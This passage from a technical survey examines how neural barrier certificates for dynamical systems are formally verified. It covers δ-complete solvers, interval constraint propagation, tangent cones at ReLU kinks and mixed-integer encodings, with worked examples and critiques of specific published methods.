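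Peruffo and colleagues ran the exact solver Z3 on three systems with barriers that were each a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. A solver call took on average 0.66 seconds with four state variables, 0.67 with six and 32 with eight. Nonlinear networks make the formulas even harder to check. Two layers with cubic activations, for example, produce a polynomial of degree nine, so Peruffo and colleagues alternate polynomial layers with linear ones to keep the degree down.

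No algorithm can decide every formula once sines are allowed. The function sin(πx) is zero exactly at the whole numbers, so formulas that contain it can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm solves all of those. Gao, Avigad and Clarke add that restricting the variables to bounded ranges does not remove the problem in general. An exact solver may still settle a particular formula, but it can't guarantee an answer for all of them. This matters for barriers because models of aircraft and robots often contain sines and networks with tanh activations contain exponentials, and Z3 handles neither function.

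### Loosening the query by delta

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by allowing the solver a small error in one direction. They write every constraint as f(x) = 0 and choose a positive number δ. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each constraint with |f(x)| ≤ δ. An inequality f(x) ≥ 0 is first rewritten as f(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable ranging from 0 to some large bound. Weakening that equation amounts to requiring f(x) ≥ −δ. The ranges of the original variables do not change.

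A solver is δ-complete if it always stops and correctly returns one of two answers:

- unsat: no state satisfies the original query.
- delta-sat: some state satisfies the loosened query.

Any state that satisfies the original query also satisfies the loosened one, so at least one of "unsat" and "delta-sat" is always correct. If the loosened query has a solution but the original has none, both are correct and the solver may return either.

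The proof that such a solver exists uses the grid argument from the previous section. For a single constraint f(x) = 0, the solver chooses a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any state and some nearby grid point, then computes |f| at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the loosened query has a solution. If every computed value is at least δ/2, then |f| is at least 3δ/8 at the grid points and at least δ/8 everywhere, so the original query has no solution.

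The argument requires a valid bound on how fast f can change, which one can compute from the formula for all the usual functions. It also requires every variable to be bounded and every function to be continuous. (The gradient of a ReLU network is discontinuous at the kinks, a problem the next section covers.) Under these assumptions, sines and exponentials are no longer an obstacle in principle. Gao and colleagues show that the loosened problem with these functions is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a formula of true-or-false variables has a solution.

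### Interval constraint propagation

A grid over the whole state space would be far too slow, so practical solvers work with boxes. A box gives each variable a range. Interval arithmetic then computes, for any function, a range guaranteed to contain all its values on that box. Interval constraint propagation combines the two:

1. Put the box that contains all the states on a list.
2. Take a box from the list and cut away any part where interval arithmetic shows that some constraint cannot hold. Repeat until nothing more comes off.
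3. If the box is now empty, go on to the next one.
4. If something remains and it is still large, split it in two and put both halves on the list.
5. If what remains is small enough, stop and return delta-sat.
6. If the list runs out, return unsat.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the cutting step with the constraint x − y² = 0, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is at least 2, then y² is at least 4, but x is at most 2, so the constraint cannot hold. The solver therefore cuts the range of y to [0, 2] without splitting anything.

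*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes a version in which a box is small enough once the computed range of f on it is no wider than δ. That range must still contain zero, since otherwise step 2 would have emptied the box. So f is within δ of zero throughout the box, and the loosened constraint holds there.

The running example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with h(x) = 0.5 − |x|, shows how a few boxes can cover infinitely many states. The third line of its query specifies a state with h = 0 and dh/dt ≤ 0, where dh/dt = |x| − |x|³. On [−0.9, 0.9], interval arithmetic places h between −0.4 and 0.5 and dh/dt between −0.729 and 0.9. These ranges don't exclude either constraint, so the solver splits the box at 0. The right half gives the same ranges, so the solver splits it at 0.45.

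- On [0, 0.45], h is at least 0.05, so it is never zero. The box goes.
- On [0.45, 0.9], h may be zero and dh/dt lies between −0.279 and 0.809. The solver splits the box at 0.675.
- On [0.45, 0.675], h may be zero, but dh/dt is at least 0.142. The box goes.
- On [0.675, 0.9], h is at most −0.175. The box goes.

The left half is symmetric. The six boxes cover all of X and none contains a violation, so the answer is unsat. A real solver would finish sooner, because the constraint 0.5 − x = 0 narrows the range [0, 0.9] to the single point 0.5 in one step.

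The bound of 0.142 is much lower than the true minimum on its box, which is 0.359. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of |x| in |x| − |x|³ as independent, so it subtracts the largest possible cube from the smallest possible |x|. Smaller boxes reduce this error, but the number of boxes can grow very quickly. Halving each of eight ranges three times produces 16.8 million boxes. The solver splits only the boxes where the answer is still open, so it can use fewer boxes than a uniform grid. Networks with many layers repeat the variables so often that this advantage can disappear, and dReal often times out on larger ReLU networks.

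The answer unsat is reliable as long as step 2 never removes a solution. To ensure this in floating-point arithmetic, the software must round every range outwards. A later section covers solvers that get this wrong. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014), dReal can also produce a logical proof of its answer for a separate program to check.

### What each answer proves about a barrier

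If a δ-complete solver returns unsat on a violation query, the barrier conditions in that query hold exactly, whatever the value of δ. Any state that violated a condition would satisfy the query, and a δ-complete solver never returns unsat for a satisfiable query.

Delta-sat shows only that some state violates a condition or comes within δ of doing so, which doesn't settle whether the original query is satisfiable. The barrier may be invalid, or it may be valid by a margin smaller than δ.

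In the running example, suppose the query gives the initial and unsafe states as ranges of x, which loosening does not change. By symmetry, we only need to consider x ≥ 0.

| Violation to look for | Loosened by 0.1 | Loosened by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state with h < 0 | x ≤ 0.3 and x > 0.4: impossible | x ≤ 0.3 and x > 0.2: true at 0.25 |
| Unsafe state with h ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0.7 and x ≤ 0.6: impossible | x ≥ 0.7 and x ≤ 0.8: true at 0.75 |
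| h = 0 with dh/dt ≤ 0 | x from 0.4 to 0.6 and dh/dt ≤ 0.1: impossible, since dh/dt is at least 0.336 | x from 0.2 to 0.8 and dh/dt ≤ 0.3: true at 0.2, where dh/dt is 0.192 |

At δ = 0.1 the loosened query has no solution, so the solver must return unsat. At δ = 0.3 the query has several, so the solver may return delta-sat even though the barrier is valid. The solver may also return unsat, as the search with six boxes did, because that answer is still correct.

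If the query states the unsafe set x ≥ 0.7 as a constraint instead of as a range for x, the solver loosens it too. At δ = 0.1, the unsafe constraint becomes x ≥ 0.6, and h ≥ 0 loosens to x ≤ 0.6. The state x = 0.6 satisfies both, so the solver is allowed to return delta-sat.

For some valid barriers, the solver may return delta-sat however small δ is. Let dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, so every trajectory is a circle around the origin, and let h = 1 − x² − y². Then dh/dt is zero everywhere. The gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary, so Nagumo's theorem applies and the disc h ≥ 0 is invariant. A query for dh/dt < 0 has no solution, but its loosened version, dh/dt < δ, holds at every state. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, meet the same problem with Lyapunov functions, whose value and derivative are both zero at the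 point where the system settles. When they use dReal, they exclude a small region around that point from the check.

The tolerance also does not reliably expose a badly posed query, such as the weak-inequality query that h(x) = x³ passes when dx/dt = −1. The loosened version of that query has solutions near x = 0, so "unsat" and "delta-sat" are both correct answers, and a δ-complete solver may return "unsat" and accept the false certificate.

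### When the solver looks for the certificate

So far, training has produced the barrier and the solver has only checked it, but a solver can also search for the barrier itself. It then has to determine whether some choice of c, the unknown coefficients of a function h, makes the conditions hold for all x. Kong and colleagues extend the δ-complete method to these exists-forall formulas. A solution is now a certificate, so delta-sat becomes the positive answer, and δ directly weakens the guarantee.

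Each condition says that, for every x, at least one of several inequalities holds, each of the form f ≥ 0 or f > 0. Loosening the formula replaces each inequality with f ≥ −δ. Delta-sat means that some choice of c satisfies the loosened conditions at every x.

The second example uses dx/dt = 0.0005x with the same sets and the same h(x) = 0.5 − |x|. Every trajectory that starts away from 0 moves outwards, and one from x = 0.3 reaches the unsafe state 0.7 after about 1,695 time units, so no valid barrier exists. The solver is asked for a function that meets the two sign conditions and satisfies dh/dt > 0 wherever |h| < 0.01. With δ = 0.001, the loosened derivative condition is dh/dt ≥ −0.001 wherever |h| < 0.009. The function h passes because dh/dt never falls below −0.00045 on X, and is −0.00025 at the boundary. The solver may therefore return h with the answer delta-sat, even though a trajectory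 that starts on its boundary at x = 0.5 enters the unsafe set after about 673 time units.

With a smaller δ, the check would reject this h but not h/100, whose derivative is 100 times smaller. If the coefficients may all be zero, the function that is zero everywhere satisfies the loosened conditions for every system and every positive δ.

The boundary condition fails even more completely if someone writes it literally as "if h = 0 then dh/dt > 0". This means that, for every x, h > 0 or h < 0 or dh/dt > 0. Loosening turns it into h ≥ −δ or h ≤ δ or dh/dt ≥ −δ. Every number is at least −δ or at most δ, so the condition is always true, whatever the dynamics. Using a band around the boundary, such as |h| < 0.01 in the example, avoids this as long as the band's half-width is greater than δ.

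The solver of Kong and colleagues looks for counterexamples while it searches, but ignores small ones. Its inner search has its own tolerance, δ′, and could otherwise return states that violate no condition. It therefore looks only for violations of at least ε, where δ′ < ε < δ. Any state it finds is then a true counterexample, and if it finds none, the conditions hold to within ε. In their experiments ε is 0.99δ, so the solver ignores a violation of half of δ.

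The remedy is to require a margin larger than δ. If the formula asks for dh/dt ≥ 0.002 and δ is 0.001, delta-sat proves dh/dt ≥ 0.001. Kong and colleagues do this in one of their two control examples, a search for a Lyapunov function for a damped pendulum. Their inequalities have a margin of 0.5 and δ is 0.05, so delta-sat proves them with a margin of 0.45. The loosening still shrinks the region covered. Their formula exempts states outside a ring with radii from 0.1 to 1, using constraints on the squared radius. Loosening those constraints by 0.05 leaves a ring with radii from about 0.245 to 0.975.

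Their other example, an oscillator whose stiffness varies with time, has no margin. With δ = 0.05, delta-sat allows both Lyapunov inequalities to fail slightly. The function they found is nevertheless valid for the times in the query, from 0.1 to 1. Its derivative is quadratic in the two state variables, and its coefficients show that it is negative at every state except the origin. That calculation, unlike the solver's answer, is a proof. The time range matters because at time π/2 the derivative is positive at some states.

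Exists-forall formulas can still give sound checks if a function is accepted only when the solver returns unsat. For a control barrier function, the formula says that there is a state at which every allowed input violates the inequality. Unsat therefore proves that every state has an allowed input that satisfies it. Edwards and colleagues expect such queries to scale poorly. They instead train a controller together with the certificate and check the closed-loop system, which removes the quantifier over inputs.

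### Is a system safe if a small perturbation would make it unsafe?

Gao and colleagues argue that delta-sat is itself useful information, because if a small perturbation would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". Gao goes further in the 2014 paper and calls the perturbed problem the one that matters, since any reasoning about continuous systems involves numerical error.

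The argument is convincing for bounded model checking, the problem they first apply it to. The formula describes the system's first n steps, and the solver checks whether they lead to an unsafe state. Loosening the formula allows a small error in each step, similar to the errors in real hardware. If the loosened steps reach the unsafe set, an engineer has good reason to be concerned.

A barrier query is different because it also contains h, so loosening the query perturbs the certificate as well as the system. In the running example, delta-sat is a permitted answer at δ = 0.3, yet the system stays safe even if a disturbance pushes it outwards at speed 0.3 forever. From any initial state it gets no further than |x| = 0.34, where the inward drift balances the push. The certificate is fragile, but its fragility depends on how h is scaled. If h is replaced by 100h, which has the same sign everywhere,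 unsat becomes the only correct answer at δ = 0.3. For proposed invariants, Gao and colleagues conclude only that either the invariant is wrong or a small perturbation would make it violate its conditions. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the system is nearly unsafe.

The defence doesn't work for exists-forall searches. The system dx/dt = 0.0005x is unsafe even without perturbation, but the tolerance makes it look safe. A smaller δ only postpones the failure, because a barrier's guarantee has no time limit. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and h = 0.5 − |x|, an outward drift of 10⁻⁶ passes the loosened test and carries the state from 0.5 to 0.7 in 200,000 time units, or a little over two days if the unit is a second.

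Gao recognises that the direction of the perturbation matters. In the 2014 paper, he recommends strengthening the conditions for properties such as stability, so that they must hold with a margin. When the problem is to find an object, such as an optimal controller, he prefers loosening them. Searching for a safety certificate fits both descriptions, but the certificate is meant to establish the property, so strengthening is the right choice.

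### What the published tools accept

Each tool below uses the solver to search for a violation of the barrier conditions and accepts a barrier only when the solver returns unsat, so none of these barriers depends on a delta-sat result. The two functions that Kong and colleagues found do depend on delta-sat results, but they are Lyapunov functions.

Zhao and colleagues pose one query for each condition. In the third, the solver searches for a state where dh/dt ≤ 0, so unsat establishes the strict inequality dh/dt > 0. Their networks use the Bent ReLU activation function, a(z) = z/2 + √(z²/4 + 0.0001), which is a ReLU with a rounded corner. They replace this curve with a narrow, straight-edged band around it, at most 0.01 high in their printed example, and let the solver choose any value in the band. An exact algebraic method proves that the curve lies inside the band, which is feasible for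 a function of one variable.

The band has the same one-sided effect as δ. It allows everything the real network can do and more, so an unsat result also holds for the network, but a violation may exist only because of the extra behavior the band allows. Zhao and colleagues use the solver iSAT3, which also uses interval constraint propagation. They note that a true barrier can fail this check, and they respond by retraining it with larger margins. For a model of an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, they raised the training margins for the three conditions from zero to 0.05, 0.07 and 0.15. iSAT3 then verified the barrier in about 17 minutes. The other three examples took between 11 seconds and 11 minutes.

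Peruffo and colleagues used dReal with δ = 10⁻⁶ on four of their eight benchmarks and Z3 on the other four. They treat a delta-sat answer as a counterexample that may be spurious and add it to the training data. This takes extra time, but it can't make them accept an invalid barrier function.

The main query establishes only the weak inequality, but the procedure has a fallback that can prove more. If the derivative check times out, the solver searches for a state with dh/dt < 0 in the band |h| < 0.05. This query is looser than the original, so it can produce spurious counterexamples. But if the answer is unsat, h never decreases while a trajectory is in the band. A trajectory that starts where h ≥ 0 can reach negative values only if h decreases in the band, so the set h ≥ 0 is invariant. This argument doesn't need the condition on the gradient that the main query requires.

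The same line of work led to the software tool FOSSIL. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) presented the first release, and Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) describe the second in *Fossil 2.0*. They describe both releases as sound. The second release adds controllers, systems that move in steps and a third solver, CVC5, alongside Z3 and dReal. The same three researchers' 2025 paper sets out its method for continuous time. With the signs converted, the query in that paper includes the condition h = 0 and dh/dt ≤ 0, so unsat proves the strict inequality and closes the gap from 2020.

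The appendix of LLM2Cert, discussed in a later section, gives δ = 10⁻⁵ for FOSSIL 2.0. This is ten times the value in the 2020 paper, but it does not make the barriers less certain, because FOSSIL accepts them only on unsat. As Edwards and colleagues note, spurious counterexamples may keep the procedure from finishing even when the candidate is valid, but they do not compromise a certificate that passes. FOSSIL also rounds the network's coefficients before the check, so the solver checks the same function that the user receives.

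This caution can lower the success rate. Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times from different random starting points and generally stopped after 25 rounds of training and checking. On their three pure safety benchmarks, 26 of the 30 runs produced a barrier. The hardest benchmark had eight state variables, and three of its ten runs failed. Two of the three benchmarks use tanh networks, which Z3 cannot handle, so their proofs depend on dReal. The four failed runs don't show whether the candidates were false or the solver could not confirm them.

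## Where a ReLU barrier has no derivative

The version of Nagumo's theorem in the first section requires h to be continuously differentiable, but a ReLU network is not. Its gradient jumps at the kinks, so dh/dt has no single value there. The kinks matter because the dynamics can drive many trajectories through the same one, even though kinks fill no volume and a random sample of states hits one with probability zero.

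### A barrier that fails at two corners

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables and one input:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

The unsafe states are those more than 3 from the origin, and u can take any value. The candidate barrier is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, a ReLU network with four neurons. The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

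If the barrier were smooth and the input unlimited, the condition could fail only at a boundary state where h decreases and the input has no effect on it. No such state exists on the edges of the diamond, because changing u by 1 always changes dh/dt by 1. Between the corners, every boundary state therefore has a suitable input:

| Edge | Gradient of h | dh/dt | Suitable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
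| Upper right | (−1, −1) | −u − 5x₂ | u ≤ −5x₂ |
| Upper left | (1, −1) | u + 2x₁ − 5x₂ | u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁ |
| Lower left | (1, 1) | u + 5x₂ | u ≥ −5x₂ |
| Lower right | (−1, 1) | −u − 2x₁ + 5x₂ | u ≤ 5x₂ − 2x₁ |

Setting u = −5 works on both right edges, and u = 5 works on both left edges. This barrier therefore passes a check that covers only states where h has a gradient.

At the top corner, (0, 1), the conditions from the two upper edges become u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5, and no input satisfies both. They conflict because dx₂/dt doesn't depend on u and equals 5 at the corner, which is the highest point of the diamond. The state therefore leaves the set there whatever the controller does.

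Many trajectories that start away from the corner also leave the diamond. Inside it, |x₁| is at most 1 − x₂, so dx₂/dt is at least 6x₂ − 1. Once x₂ exceeds 1/6, it therefore keeps rising until the state leaves. From x₂ = 0.5, this takes less than 0.153 time units. By symmetry, states with x₂ below −1/6 leave through the bottom half. These two groups of states make up 69% of the diamond, so a check that overlooks two points can accept a set even though most states in it eventually leave.

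A kink is harmless if one input satisfies the conditions of all the regions that meet there. At the right corner, (1, 0), the two conditions are u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −2, so u = −2 satisfies both. Zhang and colleagues also trained a barrier for this system and report that it passed their verification. They describe one kink on its boundary, at (−0.19, 2.91), where four regions meet. A more negative input raises dh/dt in all four, so a sufficiently negative input satisfies all their conditions.

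But if those coordinates are in the order (x₁, x₂), the trained barrier can't be valid. At any safe state with x₂ ≥ 2.91, x₂ increases at a rate of at least 11.5 whatever the input, so the state is more than 3 from the origin within 0.01 time units. This objection doesn't apply if the order is (x₂, x₁).

### Tangent cones

To handle corners, we need a condition stated in terms of the set itself instead of the gradient of h. Such a condition can use the directions in which you can move from a boundary state x without immediately leaving the set. On a smooth stretch of boundary, these directions fill a half-space. At the top corner of the diamond, they fill only a downward-facing quarter of the plane. At a notch, where a wedge is missing from the set, they fill more than half of the plane.

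The Bouligand tangent cone makes this precise. A direction v belongs to the cone at x if the distance from x + tv to the set, divided by t, comes arbitrarily close to zero as t shrinks to zero. The point x + tv may lie outside the set, but only by a distance that is tiny compared with the distance travelled from x.

Nagumo's condition covers sets with corners. A closed set is invariant under a locally Lipschitz motion f if and only if f(x) lies in the set's tangent cone at x for every boundary state x.

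If h is smooth and its gradient is non-zero, the cone consists of the directions v with ∇h·v ≥ 0, so the new condition reduces to the earlier one. The new condition also handles the cubic example, h(x) = x³ with dx/dt = −1, even though the gradient vanishes at 0. The set is x ≥ 0 and its tangent cone at 0 contains only the directions v ≥ 0. Since −1 is outside this cone, the condition correctly fails.

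For a ReLU network, Zhang and colleagues express the cone as inequalities. Each boundary state must have an input and an adjoining linear region for which the motion does not point out of the region and h does not decrease in it. At the top of the diamond, staying in the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, while keeping h from decreasing there requires u ≤ −5. For the left-hand region, the same two requirements are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No input satisfies either pair, so the barrier fails the condition.

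Their lemma applies this test to any control policy, which is too general. If dx/dt = u, the policy u = −3x^(2/3) gives the system from the first section, which has many solutions starting at x = 0. With h(x) = x, this policy passes the test because the velocity at x = 0 is zero, and zero lies in every tangent cone. Some solutions still leave the set, so the lemma also needs the assumption that only one trajectory starts from each state.

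A second cone, the Clarke tangent cone, is stricter. It requires the distance divided by t to tend to zero when you start from any nearby state in the set, not only from x. The two cones differ at a notch, such as the origin in the set x₂ ≤ |x₁|, which is the whole plane except for a wedge above the origin. From the origin you can move horizontally to the right and stay in the set, so (1, 0) is in the Bouligand cone. If you start slightly to the left, on the sloping edge of the wedge, moving right takes you out of the set, so (1, 0) is not in the Clarke cone. The Clarke cone contains only directions that point down at 45 degrees or more.

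Ren and colleagues quote a theorem that, for a closed-loop system with locally Lipschitz f, f(x) lies in one cone at every boundary state exactly when it lies in the other at every boundary state. In the notch example, suppose f points right at the origin. Because f is continuous, it also points almost exactly right at nearby states on the left edge, where that direction leads out of the set. The Bouligand condition therefore fails at those states, although it holds at the origin.

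Zhang and colleagues call the cone in their condition the Clarke cone in their main text, but it is the Bouligand cone, as Ren and colleagues say. The definition in Zhang and colleagues' appendix keeps the starting state fixed, which makes it the Bouligand cone. Their formula also gives a union of cones, one for each adjoining region. At the notch this union is not convex, so it can't be a Clarke cone, which is always convex. The wrong name doesn't affect their proof, which uses the definition.

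### One inequality for each piece of boundary

The Clarke cone gives a simpler test, because at a kink it is the intersection of half-spaces, one for each region that contributes a full piece of the boundary. In n dimensions, a full piece is a flat piece with n − 1 dimensions, such as a line segment in two dimensions. Regions that touch the boundary only at a corner or along a lower-dimensional edge add no half-space.

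This leads to the main theorem of Ren and colleagues. Let w be the gradient of h in a linear region. For a closed-loop system, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if, in every region that contributes a full piece of the boundary,

w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x in that region, kinks included.

(The paper first prints this with a strict inequality, but its proof and its version for ReLU networks use the weak one.)

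No controller can pass this test at the top of the diamond, because its control input would have to be both at most −5 and at least 5. The theorem therefore rules out every locally Lipschitz controller. The theorem also covers boundaries that run along a kink, because both neighbouring regions then contribute the same full piece and the test applies to each region.

The theorem assumes that f is locally Lipschitz, that h is zero exactly on the boundary of the set and positive exactly in its interior, and that the set is regular closed. A regular closed set equals its interior plus the boundary of that interior, so it has no isolated points or thin whiskers.

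Without this assumption, the test can accept a false barrier. Let h = −|x₁| − |x₂|, which is non-negative only at the origin. None of its four regions contributes a full piece of boundary, so the test has nothing to check, yet any motion at the origin leaves the set. A trained network is unlikely to produce such a set by chance, because it would have to equal exactly zero at the top of a peak or along a ridge. Such sets are still possible, so a complete check should either rule them out or test every region that touches the boundary.

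Splitting the query by region also gives a δ-complete solver the continuous functions it needs. Within one region the gradient is a fixed vector w, so the solver checks whether the region contains a state where h(x) = 0 and w·f(x) < 0. Each region includes its edges, so the solver tests a kink once for every region in the query that contains it. The next section covers how to find all the regions and how long that takes.

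### Is it wrong to treat the derivative as a step function?

Ren and colleagues write that two other papers lack mathematical rigour: Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks*, and Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*. Both treat the derivative of ReLU as a step function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. (Zhao, Chen and colleagues are a different group from the Zhao and colleagues of earlier sections, whose Bent ReLU networks have no kinks.)

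Ren and colleagues argue in their appendix that the smooth version of Nagumo's theorem does not apply, because it requires a continuous derivative and the derivative of a ReLU is a step function. This is correct, but it only shows a gap in the proof. The barriers that these checks accept may still be valid.

Whether they are depends on what the check does when a neuron's input is exactly zero. Suppose it always uses the value 0 there, and consider the network

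h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

This function equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. At x = 0, however, both neurons receive zero, and the step function gives a slope of 0. Suppose dx/dt = −1 and the initial and unsafe states are those of the cubic example. The only boundary state is then x = 0, where the check computes dh/dt = 0 and accepts, although the system is unsafe. The system is closed-loop, the motion is constant and the set is regular closed, so the step function alone causes the error.

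Skipping the kinks is no safer. Doubling the second term gives h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x), which has slope 1 to the right of 0 and slope 2 to the left. The only boundary state, x = 0, is now a true kink, so a check that skips kinks tests nothing and accepts h.

A check that tries both values at zero avoids these errors, at least for a closed-loop system with locally Lipschitz motion. The proof takes four steps:

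1. Let x be a boundary state and v = f(x) the motion there. Since the network has finitely many regions, the straight path x + tv stays inside a single region that contains x for a short time.
2. If w is the gradient in that region, then h(x + tv) = t(w·v).
3. The check has tested that region at x, so w·v ≥ 0 and x + tv lies in the set.
4. The motion is therefore in the Bouligand cone at every boundary state, and the set is invariant.

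This argument does not require a regular closed set or a non-zero gradient. In the cubic example, w·v was zero but h still decreased because h was curved. This cannot happen with a ReLU network, which is linear on each region, because a linear function with zero slope stays at zero. However, the check may reject a valid barrier, because a region that touches the boundary only at a corner may fail the inequality there even though the motion never enters that region.

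If w·f ≥ 0 holds at all boundary states inside a region, it also holds at any kink that those states approach, because f is continuous and w is fixed. Under Ren and colleagues' assumptions, checking the interiors of regions is therefore enough, except where the boundary runs along a kink. There, as in the doubled example, the interiors contain no boundary states that approach the kink, so the continuity argument doesn't apply.

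### What this rescues

*Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, describes such a check. It defines the derivative of ReLU at zero as 0, the choice that failed above, but the check does not use this definition. Instead, the check computes the gradient from a variable t for each neuron, which is constrained to be 0 for a negative input and 1 for a positive one. When the input is exactly zero, t can be either 0 or 1.

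The paper's proof is wrong here because it sets t to 0 whenever the input is zero or less. The error is harmless, because the optimiser minimises dh/dt over all permitted values of t. For h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with dx/dt = −1, the computed slope at zero can be 0, 1 or 2, so the minimum dh/dt is −2 and the check rejects h. The check covers every region that touches the boundary. It also covers some combinations of t that belong to no region, but these can only cause extra rejections.

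The four-step proof therefore applies, and the derivative condition that Zhao, Chen and colleagues check establishes invariance. Their experiments cover eight continuous systems and three hybrid systems, which switch between different equations of motion. The largest system has 12 state variables. The results do not depend on the faulty definition, but they do depend on the optimiser's arithmetic.

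The same reasoning extends to the 2022 paper if the values of dh/dt it checks include those for both slopes of every neuron at zero. Zhang and colleagues place it among the methods that check a barrier for a fixed controller, so the system is closed-loop. According to Ren and colleagues, it over-approximates the possible values of dh/dt and uses mixed-integer programming to check the inequality for all of them. If the condition holds, kinks do not invalidate the barriers it accepts. Ren and colleagues' theorem also fills the gap in this case, because a check that covers all regions covers those the theorem requires.

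### Why a free input is different

Hu and colleagues leave the controller unspecified and require that every boundary state has some allowed input for which h does not fall. They cite Nagumo's theorem to conclude that the set can be kept invariant. Continuity no longer helps, because the input may change abruptly between regions. On the diamond, it jumps from 5 to −5 at the top.

With the four-neuron network, a step function happens to catch the problem. At the top corner the two neurons for |x₁| cancel, so the computed gradient is (0, −1), dh/dt is −5 for every input, and the check rejects. But the same function can be written with different neurons. For x₁ ≥ −2,

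1 − |x₁| = ReLU(x₁ + 2) − 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁).

At x₁ = 0, the computed slope is now 1 if the step function's value there is 0, and −1 if the value is 1. Either way, the gradient at the top corner matches that of one of the two upper edges, and an input of 5 or −5 satisfies the condition. The other three corners also pass. The condition in Hu and colleagues' theorem therefore holds at every boundary state, even with inputs limited to between −5 and 5. But no controller can keep the system in the diamond, so the theorem is false, not just incompletely proved.

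Trying both values at zero doesn't fix this, because the check may then find a different input for each value. Zhang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the corner, which is that a single input works for every region the state might enter. The notch shows that this condition isn't necessary. Let dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = 1, with u between −2 and 2. The right edge of the notch requires u ≥ 1 and the left edge requires u ≤ −1. No input satisfies both at the origin, but u = 2 moves the state to the right without leaving the set. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also give a condition that considers one region at a time and requires the motion to stay in that region.

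Some checks with a free input are still sound at kinks. Suppose a check finds a suitable input for each gradient of the regions that meet at a kink, and for every weighted average of those gradients. If the allowed inputs form a box, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that one input works for all of them. The diamond correctly fails this stronger test because no input works for (0, −1), the average of (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

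Methods that bound each component of the gradient by a range include these averages automatically, as long as they look for a suitable input for every gradient in the range. Hu and colleagues use linear bounds on the gradient over small boxes around the boundary. Their theorem is false for ReLU networks, but the barriers they verified may still be valid if those bounds and the chosen inputs cover the averages at every kink.

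## Exact checks: mixed-integer programs and enumeration of linear regions

A ReLU network is linear on each of its regions, so a checker can split one hard problem about the whole network into many easier ones about linear functions. It can give each neuron an on-off variable and let an optimiser choose the region, or it can list the regions and check them one by one. Papers call both approaches exact. Both do treat the network exactly, but their results also depend on conditions on the dynamics, the optimiser and the search for regions.

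### A ReLU as four linear constraints

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. To fit a neuron into this form, let z be its input and suppose that z always lies in [−1, 2]. The output is y = max(0, z). Add a binary variable t, which can only be 0 or 1, and require

- y ≥ 0,
- y ≥ z,
- y ≤ 2t,
- y ≤ z + 1 − t.

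If t = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first then forces z ≥ 0. If t = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second forces z ≤ 0. The remaining constraint in each case holds because z lies in [−1, 2]. The solutions are therefore exactly the points on the graph of ReLU. At z = 0, t can take either value.

The numbers 2 and 1 come from the range of z and must be correct. If z can reach 2 but the constraint is y ≤ t, the program excludes every state with z > 1, and the optimiser cannot find a violation there.

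A range that is too wide does no such harm, but it slows the search. The optimiser starts by letting t take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For the range [−1, 2], the relaxed program allows y to reach 2/3 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. For [−100, 200], it allows almost 67. If the relaxed minimum settles the question, the optimiser stops. Otherwise it fixes some t at 0, then at 1, and solves both cases. In the worst case it tries all 2ᵏ combinations for k neurons.

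In discrete time, condition 3 needs no derivative. The optimiser minimises h at the next state over all current states with h ≥ 0, and the condition holds if the minimum is not negative. If the next state depends linearly on the current state and the input, and a ReLU network chooses the input, then every part of the problem is linear or a ReLU, so the mixed-integer program represents it exactly. For h(x) = 0.5 − |x| and a system that halves x at each step, the program has four binary variables, two for h at the current state and two for h at the next state, and its minimum is 0.25.

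In continuous time, the gradient of h depends on the binary variables tⱼ. If h is a constant plus a sum of terms aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), then its time derivative is the sum of the terms aⱼ·tⱼ·sⱼ, where sⱼ = wⱼ·f(x). The product p = t·s isn't linear, but linear constraints can encode it too. For s in [−1, 2], the constraints −t ≤ p ≤ 2t and s − 2(1 − t) ≤ p ≤ s + (1 − t) give p = s when t = 1 and p = 0 when t = 0. Deeper networks need this step once per layer. If f is piecewise linear, the program is again exact, apart from the extra rejections at kinks described in the previous section.

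### When the dynamics are curved

The running example, dx/dt = −x + x³, has a cubic term, which a mixed-integer linear program can't contain. The usual remedy is to replace x³ with a new variable c and constrain c to a band that contains the curve. On [0, 0.9], that band can be 0 ≤ c ≤ 0.81x. At the boundary state x = 0.5, this guarantees that dh/dt = x − c is at least 0.095. The true value is 0.375, so the band reduces the margin by about three quarters, but the proof still succeeds.

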